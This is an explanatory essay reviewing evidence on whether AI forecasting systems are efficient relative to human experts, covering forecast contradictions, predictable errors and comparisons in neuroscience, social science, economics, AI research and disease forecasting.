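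Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. This profit averaged about 0.2 cents for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

Irrelevant details made the contradictions worse. When the person asking GPT-OSS-120B mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, or that they felt optimistic, the guaranteed profit rose significantly, and about tenfold for some remarks. If an irrelevant "70%" pulls the forecasts for an event and for its opposite towards 70%, the two will add up to more than 100%.

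The model usually answered each question in a separate session. When it got all 14 questions about a share at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. This may help to explain why de Neufville writes in Telling the Future that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. They may still break that rule when they can't see their other answers.

Contradictions also occur on ordinary forecasting questions, and some are much larger. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes tests of a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The forecaster estimated the probability of each event and of its opposite. These should add up to 100%, but the sums were off by a root-mean-square 22 percentage points.

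Correcting a contradiction can worsen the forecast we care about. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5 points. The larger win implies the smaller, so either the 40% is too low or the 50% is too high. As with FiveThirtyNine's forecasts about Iran, changing both to their average, 45%, is sure to improve their combined Brier score. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and changing it to 45% makes it worse.

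On the ForecastBench questions, moving contradictory forecasts to the nearest consistent values reduced the Brier score by 2.8%, from 0.152 to about 0.147. Someone using only logic could therefore have made this forecaster slightly more accurate. A small model trained to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together reduced the Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. The forecaster had evidently found useful evidence while answering one question and failed to use it on another. A person who read the related answers might also have noticed the unused evidence.

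Other attempts have not improved accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested models against ten rules of probability in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They counted a contradiction as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini contradicted itself at least that badly on more than half of the pairs of an event and its opposite. The team also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules it was correcting for, but not reliably on the others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

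More consistent models tended to be more accurate in that study. One especially informative rule was that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. On questions from forecasting platforms, the size of a model's violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with its Brier score. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training models with rewards for accurate forecasts also made them contradict themselves less.

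### Faults in the machinery

Bot makers report several faults that have little to do with judgement. Some bots treat a question that is still open as if it had already resolved, and give a near-certain forecast. Others confuse units, a bug that lost one developer 80 points on a single tournament question. Agents also can't read some web pages that people can, and de Neufville says JavaScript is a particular obstacle.

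When a bot gets units wrong, the direction of the error may be obvious once we see the forecast, even though we couldn't predict beforehand whether the number would be a thousand times too high or too low. If a bot forecasts that a carmaker will deliver 400 cars in a quarter, and the carmaker usually delivers 400,000, anyone who follows the industry knows the forecast is too low. Similarly, if a bot gives 99% to an event because it wrongly treats the event as having happened, someone who knows the question is still open can usually tell that 99% is too high. If the true chance is 60%, correcting the forecast to 60% improves its expected Brier score by 0.39² ≈ 0.15.

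Errors caused by unreadable pages are harder to predict, because only someone who has read the page knows which way the missing information should move the forecast. If an election commission publishes its results in a table that the bot can't load, the bot might be too confident in either candidate. The bot is inefficient relative to people who have seen the table, but knowing that it can't read the site does little to help anyone else correct its forecast.

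These faults affect a single bot more than a team. If one bot in ten misreads a unit, the team's median forecast hardly changes, but a page that none of the bots can read affects them all. Developers can also fix many of these faults, which de Neufville takes as a sign that AI agents are not close to their limit. He expects other weaknesses to be harder to fix, such as misapplying probability or missing connections that other forecasters would make, though he notes that people share them.

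### Forecasts of AI progress

Astral Codex Ten says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the most striking example, from summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. (These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) This counts as an underestimate only if an AI has solved one, and claims that one has are unverified. Even a confirmed solution would be weak evidence of bias on its own, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20.

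In the Forecasting Research Institute's February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench in 2028, the earliest date of any group. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment. One superforecaster predicted that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". Five months later, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. Parity isn't a clear win, so none of these dates has been proved wrong, but the later ones look much too cautious.

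De Neufville changed his mind too. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, which he thinks was probably true at the time. He also doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing new insights. Their success on open mathematical problems persuaded him otherwise.

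Forecasters could keep making this mistake if their usual method doesn't suit the subject. Good forecasters typically start from how often something has happened and adjust a little for the present case. Suppose a test score rises by 4 points one year, 8 the next and 16 the year after. Someone who always predicts a repeat of last year's gain will be 4 points too low and then 8 points too low, despite updating every year. People who reason from broad theories usually forecast badly, but in AI they may have done better by trusting scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power and data.

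Some experts think people underestimated AI progress from 2022 to 2026 because progress was unusually fast, not because their forecasts were biased. A single surprise like this can make many forecasts look too low at once. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 AI milestones a 10% chance, and 12 of them happen. If the milestones were independent, the odds against at least 12 happening would be many millions to one. But suppose there was a one-in-six chance of fast progress, which would give each milestone a 60% chance, and that otherwise none could happen. Each milestone would still have a 10% chance overall, so the forecasts would be right, but the chance of at least 12 happening would be about 10%. On this view, there is no reason to expect people's next forecasts to be too low.

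A single underestimate of AI progress could explain many failed forecasts, but it is a weaker explanation for failures every year, because forecasters in 2025 had already seen the progress of 2023 and 2024 and could take it into account. If each year's progress were equally likely to be above or below what they expected, the chance of underestimating it five years in a row would be 1 in 32. That favours a real bias, although forecasts made in different years often cover some of the same period. People also collect examples of underestimated progress more eagerly than examples of overestimated progress. One example of an overestimate is the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of when AI would match superforecasters, which it pushed back by six months between October 2025 and March 2026.

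A bias that a model shares with a group of people doesn't make it inefficient relative to them. If a model and a group of superforecasters both give 10% to milestones that happen 40% of the time, the superforecasters' forecasts can't improve the model's. But if someone else gives 40% to the same milestones, that person's expected Brier score is 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the model. The model is inefficient relative to anyone who can reliably correct its forecasts in this way.

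Being right in one year of fast AI progress isn't enough to show that people can predict the models' errors, because those who always expect fast progress will be right that year too. A fair test would also include questions about things AI would fail to do. Employees of AI companies may have an advantage, since some have seen the results of unreleased models.

Anyone convinced that the bias will last could recalibrate a model by raising all of its forecasts about AI progress. Asking the model to correct itself seems to work less well. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model instructed to adopt a fast view of AI progress gives higher probabilities on every question about AI, without really working out the implications. Raising every forecast might correct the average, but it wouldn't help to distinguish near milestones from distant ones.

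### Forecasts years ahead

AI forecasters have almost no track record on questions that take years to resolve, so claims that people forecast them better are opinions. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, told the New York Times in early 2026 that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". This argument isn't very convincing, because superforecasters also rely on past frequencies and bots can read today's news. De Neufville used to put more weight on the practical judgement people gain from living in the world. He now thinks people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, which is less of a problem for an AI.

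People haven't demonstrated much skill at these horizons either. Astral Codex Ten mentions only one encouraging result, a study of 25-year forecasts that covered only human forecasters. If people know almost nothing useful about an event ten years away, a model could be efficient relative to them just by giving a sensible base rate.

Researchers can look for contradictions in long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency checks from questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B to forecast a share's return on a single day either two, five or ten years away. They found that betting against its contradictory forecasts would guarantee a profit of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar staked at each horizon. Those contradictions show that the forecasts were inefficient, but a lack of contradictions wouldn't have shown that they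 were efficient, since consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

Games offer a faster test of accuracy. In the strategy game Freeciv, the nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so anyone who knew the models' record could have improved the long-range forecasts by moving them towards 50%. The models also greatly overestimated how much gold a civilisation would have. At the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentile, the level they had given outcomes only a 10% chance of falling below. Ten people tried similar questions in a pilot, and their average forecast did about as well as spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Freeciv is much simpler than world politics, and its computer-controlled players follow fixed rules.

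For real events, ForecastBench already has some of the forecasts needed for a comparison. In July 2024, it collected forecasts from superforecasters and models on the same dataset questions, for dates up to ten years away. The last of those questions will resolve in 2034.

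## Has any single domain shown models to be efficient relative to experts?

No domain seems to have met the standard yet. Models have beaten neuroscientists at recognising real research results, and AI-written programs have matched or beaten the combined forecasts of teams of disease modellers. But in neuroscience and social science, researchers found that human judgements still improved the models' answers, and nobody seems to have published work that tested this in the other fields.

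### Data series

Models have their clearest lead over superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions, where 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models may have an advantage here because the questions involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often things happen.

But superforecasters may be the wrong experts for this comparison. Good Judgment points out that even before AI, nobody would have hired a team of them to predict a city's temperature next month, because meteorological models already did that. For an economic series, the equivalent expert is a statistician with a time-series model, which projects the series from its past values.

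Suppose the question is whether an index will be higher in a month than it is today. If its monthly changes have averaged +1 point with a standard deviation of 4, and roughly follow a bell curve, the chance of a rise is about 60%. A better model would also account for the season and recent volatility. Once a statistician has written the program, it can produce forecasts for hundreds of such questions in seconds.

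Even very simple methods can be hard for people to beat. Between May 2020 and April 2021, a consortium of social scientists called the Forecasting Collaborative ran two tournaments in which academics made monthly forecasts. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, the experts were on average no more accurate than simple statistical methods such as historical averages. So a model could be more accurate than human experts on a data series and still be less accurate than a simple formula available to all of them.

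In its July announcement, the institute compares the AI entries only with superforecasters. Somebody could enter standard time-series forecasts in ForecastBench and check whether they improve the best AI system's forecasts. An AI system that can run code could fit the same time-series model itself, so it has access to the statistician's reasoning, as in Yudkowsky's argument about the star. But it might choose an unsuitable model, or overrule a good one because of a news story.

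Efficiency would mean little on questions that are close to coin tosses, such as whether a share will rise next week. But the models that Andrews and Sarkar tested were not efficient even there, because their forecasts of share returns contradicted one another.

### Results of neuroscience studies

Models did much better than human experts on BrainBench, a test of predicting neuroscience findings. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists on the team rewrote each one so that it reported a substantially different result but still made sense. Test-takers saw both versions and had to pick the real one.

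Instead of asking the models for a written answer, Luo and colleagues measured each version's perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the text well, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The 15 models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Counting only answers from people in the top 20% of self-reported expertise on each case raised human accuracy to 66.2%.

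Students gave about 40% of the human answers, so "experts" somewhat overstates the group's expertise. The comparison is also between models and individual people. If five people are each right 63.4% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 74% of the time. That is still less accurate than the models, and real people's mistakes overlap, so their majority vote would probably have been less accurate than 74%.

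The models might have seen the real abstracts in training, because they were already public. Luo and colleagues checked for signs of memorisation by looking for passages that a model predicts easily but an ordinary compression program can't shrink much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, the measure may not detect this kind of leakage, because for models with known training data it gave similar results for articles they had seen and articles they hadn't. Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have appeared online before training ended. A model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, with the test cases excluded, also beat the experts.

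The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that had been rewritten, so they must have used the background and methods too. Their success therefore can't be due only to the rewritten sentences sounding less natural. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models trained on text in reverse order, which also excelled at BrainBench. This suggests that a model can do well by learning statistical patterns without reading the way people do. That doesn't count against the models' efficiency, which depends only on how good their answers are, but it does make BrainBench a weaker guide to how they would do if asked directly for the probability of a result.

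BrainBench is also one of the few cases where researchers have tested combining human and model answers. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined human answers with those of three Llama 2 chat models on 100 cases. They turned each answer into a number whose sign showed the chosen version and whose size showed the confidence behind it, then used logistic regression to weight each team member. Adding a person improved every model and every team of models, and helped a single model more than adding a second model did.

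When Yáñez and colleagues ignored confidence and used only the choices, teams with a person were no longer reliably better than teams of models. This is partly because the models were more accurate. Suppose a model is right 81% of the time, a neuroscientist is right 63% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the model is right 71% of the time, so without confidence ratings the team should always choose the model's answer. The person can improve the team's choices only by being very sure on a case where the model is unsure.

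The person's vote can still improve the model's probability. In the same example, the model's answer is right 88% of the time when the person agrees with it and 71% when the person doesn't. Using the vote would lower the Brier score from 0.154 to about 0.147.

The test shows that these models were not efficient relative to neuroscientists, but Yáñez and colleagues chose conditions in which people had a good chance of helping. GPT-4 wrote the false versions of these 100 abstracts, and the models' lead was smaller on those than on false versions written by neuroscientists. They also avoided the best-performing models, because a model that is rarely wrong leaves people little to correct. The test would need repeating with current models.

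The original study also suggests that people and models have different knowledge. A case's difficulty for one model had an average correlation of 0.75 with its difficulty for other models, but only 0.15 with its difficulty for people. The true correlation with people is probably higher, because each case had only about five human answers, which makes its measured difficulty for people very noisy.

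### Social-science and economics experiments

In social science, GPT-4 matched human forecasters but made an error the humans could easily have corrected. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and researchers then compare the two groups' answers to a question. The team had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample under each condition, and used the difference between conditions as the model's prediction of the effect.

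GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts across 469 effects. Its predictions also correlated strongly with the results of studies that were not public before its training data ended, so leakage probably doesn't explain its success. Its correlations were lower on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many treatments, but were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

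However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says its predictions were around twice the real results. If GPT-4 predicts that a message will raise support for a policy by 10 points, someone who knows its record should expect about 5. This is a clear failure of efficiency, but the main accuracy measure, correlation with the real results, doesn't reveal it because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

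According to Bickley, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was also more accurate than using either alone. If the researchers measured this by correlation too, the improvement can't have come only from shrinking the predictions, so people must have known something about which treatments would work better. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this result may not apply to its successors.

An earlier, smaller study, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), found a similar tie in forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts' correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Since all the results came from one experiment, the difference between 0.89 and 0.87 is very weak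 evidence about which forecaster is better in general.

It's also unclear who the experts in this field are. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied human forecasts for 100 research projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. On average, people overestimated treatment effects, as GPT-4 does, though someone who had read the study could correct for this bias.

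Newer models seem to judge the size of effects much better. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised trials. The models had no web access, and Vivalt tested each one only on papers whose results first appeared after its reported knowledge cutoff. This left 862 questions from 21 papers for GPT-6 Astra.

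Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, so an effect of 0.1 on exam scores means that scores rose by a tenth of their usual spread. Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For each result, they gave a range meant to contain it 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained between 75% and 83% of the results, while GPT-5.1's contained only 65%. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86. If the line predicts results from forecasts, a forecast effect of 0.10 corresponds to a real effect of about 0.086 on average, which means Astra exaggerated effects far less than GPT-4 did.

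Leakage remains possible, because economists often present their findings before they publish a paper. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and asked the models what results they remembered. They recalled some from papers that the search had already excluded, but none from the papers in the study. The models still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to about half of the papers, starting with those they had forecast best. A registered plan can also include results from a pilot study, in which case the model is partly repeating what the researchers found, but accuracy was similar without the papers that had such results.

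The study has no human forecasts of the same effects. Part of Astra's error comes from random variation in the trials, which nobody could predict. On the questions where Vivalt could estimate this variation, it accounted for about 0.009 of a mean squared error of 0.024. An expert who knew every true effect exactly could have removed only the remaining 0.015. Real experts might remove a third of that or none. Asking the repeat forecasters from DellaVigna and Vivalt's project to predict the next batch of trials would show how much they can remove.

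### Experiments on AI

A model has beaten human experts by a wide margin at predicting which AI research ideas will work, though the experts' forecasts were rather weak. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which people and a model see two ideas, such as two methods of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and predict which will do better on a set of benchmarks. The model was a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the task and a tool for finding related papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the experts, who came from a group of 25.

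A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so beating these experts doesn't show much, and even efficiency relative to them would be easy. The researchers checked that the model wasn't relying on superficial clues, such as which idea was more complex, and also tested it on unpublished ideas. But experts who work on the exact methods in question, or who have more time to think, might do better than chance and have something to add to the model's predictions.

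*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the same task to 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. It aims to train much smaller models to pick the winner, so that automated research systems can discard weak ideas before running experiments.

A harder task is to predict how much an idea will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs. They then asked five models to predict each program's new score from its current score and the proposed change. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. A straight line fitted to its predictions and the results accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38.

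Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much the changes matter. They fitted a line that predicts the model's forecast from the actual result, and its slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5. So when a change really improved the score by 1 unit, the model had predicted an average improvement of about 0.61. (The units are standard deviations of the results on each task.)

This doesn't show a predictable error, because it starts from the result. Even an efficient forecaster would have a slope below 1. For example, someone who can't tell good ideas from bad ones should predict roughly the average change every time, and will seem to underestimate every large change. To find a predictable error, we have to start from the forecast and look at the average result.

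Bansal and colleagues' figures are enough to work this out. The slope of forecasts on results, multiplied by the slope of results on forecasts, equals R². For Opus 5.5, the slope of results on forecasts is therefore

$$\frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 unit, the average improvement was about 0.8. For the other four models, it was between 0.62 and 0.72. An efficient forecaster would have a slope of 1 on this measure, so all five models predicted changes that were too large, contrary to what the paper's headline suggests. If the 269 usable results were independent, the standard error of the slope for Opus 5.5 would be about 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Anyone who knew this record could probably have improved the forecasts by shrinking them, but the paper includes no predictions from human researchers, so we can't tell from it whether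 they know anything more specific.

### Disease outbreaks

Disease forecasting has the most suitable human experts of any domain here. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates forecasting hubs, where specialist teams submit forecasts every week. According to the 2025 preprint of *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, dozens of teams from universities, companies and government take part in the COVID-19 hub. The hub combines their forecasts into an ensemble, which is the standard to beat.

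The AI in these comparisons writes the forecasting program and does not make the forecasts itself. A language model proposes a program, the system scores it on past data, and the model then revises the more promising versions. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used this method to predict COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024–25 season after the season was over. Their error score was 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the CDC ensemble, an improvement of 11%. (The score penalises forecasters both for giving wide ranges and for outcomes that fall outside them.)

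In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) attribute nearly all of that improvement to leakage. Hospitals often report late, so the first figure for a week can change a lot. If the first reports showed 60 admissions and later ones raised the figure to 100, the teams would have had to forecast from 60, while the AI-written program, working after the season, would have started from 100.

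Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure had been revised. The program and the ensemble were equally accurate where the revision was no more than 1%, but the program was 31% better where it was more than 25%. The nine forecasts with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the program's lead. None of the safeguards against leaked news articles or memorised answers would have caught this leak, because it was in the ordinary data.

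*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test that avoided this problem. The team submitted forecasts throughout the 2025–26 season for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another common winter infection. This time they combined several AI-written programs, and the combination consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles, even though there was little past data on RSV. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier result, call the live performance convincing and note that the system topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. They also warn that forecasters' rankings can change a lot from one season to the next.

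This is probably the best evidence in any of these domains that AI can equal the relevant experts, since the test was live and compared the AI with an ensemble of specialist teams' forecasts. But it doesn't show that the AI was efficient, because wherever it only tied with the ensemble, adding the teams' forecasts might still have improved its own. As with the Brier score, the average of two tied forecasts scores at least as well as either one. Nobody seems to have published such an average, although the hubs collect the forecasts needed to calculate it.

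Late reporting may also let people predict the programs' errors. An epidemiologist might know that a certain state's initial figures for the last week of December are always too low. If a program uses those figures without correcting them, its forecast will probably be too low as well. A program can learn this pattern from earlier versions of the data, but only if someone has saved those versions and supplied them.

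### Weather and games

Machine-learning weather models are specialised systems, not language models. Some, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, learn from decades of weather records and have outscored leading physics-based models on many measures. But these comparisons are only between programs, so they don't show whether a meteorologist who sees the output could still improve it, for example by knowing that fog tends to linger in a particular valley.

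Chess shows how an AI can be far better than people without being efficient relative to all of them. An Arbital entry says that an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as efficient. If the program makes a surprising move, the player should conclude that the move is strong or that the one they expected was bad. But a grandmaster with hours to study the position might still have found a better move than the programs available when the entry was written. Go programs far above human level have also had weaknesses that people could exploit.

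The table compares the domains. The last column shows whether anyone has tested if people could improve the AI's answers, or what else is known about its predictable errors.

| Domain | Human standard | Accuracy | Evidence on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data series on ForecastBench | Superforecasters, in 2024 | Many AI entries rank higher | No known blend with statisticians' forecasts |
| Neuroscience results | 171 neuroscientists | Models 81.4%, people 63.4% | People improved the answers of three older models |
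| Social-science experiments | Pooled human forecasts, including experts' | About equal | Human forecasts improved GPT-4's, which were about twice too large |
| Economics trials | None | Better than simple benchmarks | No test with people |
| Choosing between AI research ideas | Experts in language processing | Model 64.4%, people 48.9% | No known test |
| Size of effects in AI experiments | None | Best R² 0.49 | Predicted changes were too large on average |
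| Disease outbreaks | CDC ensembles of specialist teams | AI equal or better in 2025–26 | No known blend with the ensembles |
| Weather | None in the comparisons with physics-based models | Better than those models on many measures | Not settled by those comparisons |
| Chess | Ordinary players and grandmasters | Programs far stronger than both | Efficient relative to ordinary players, but not to all humans when Arbital's entry was written |
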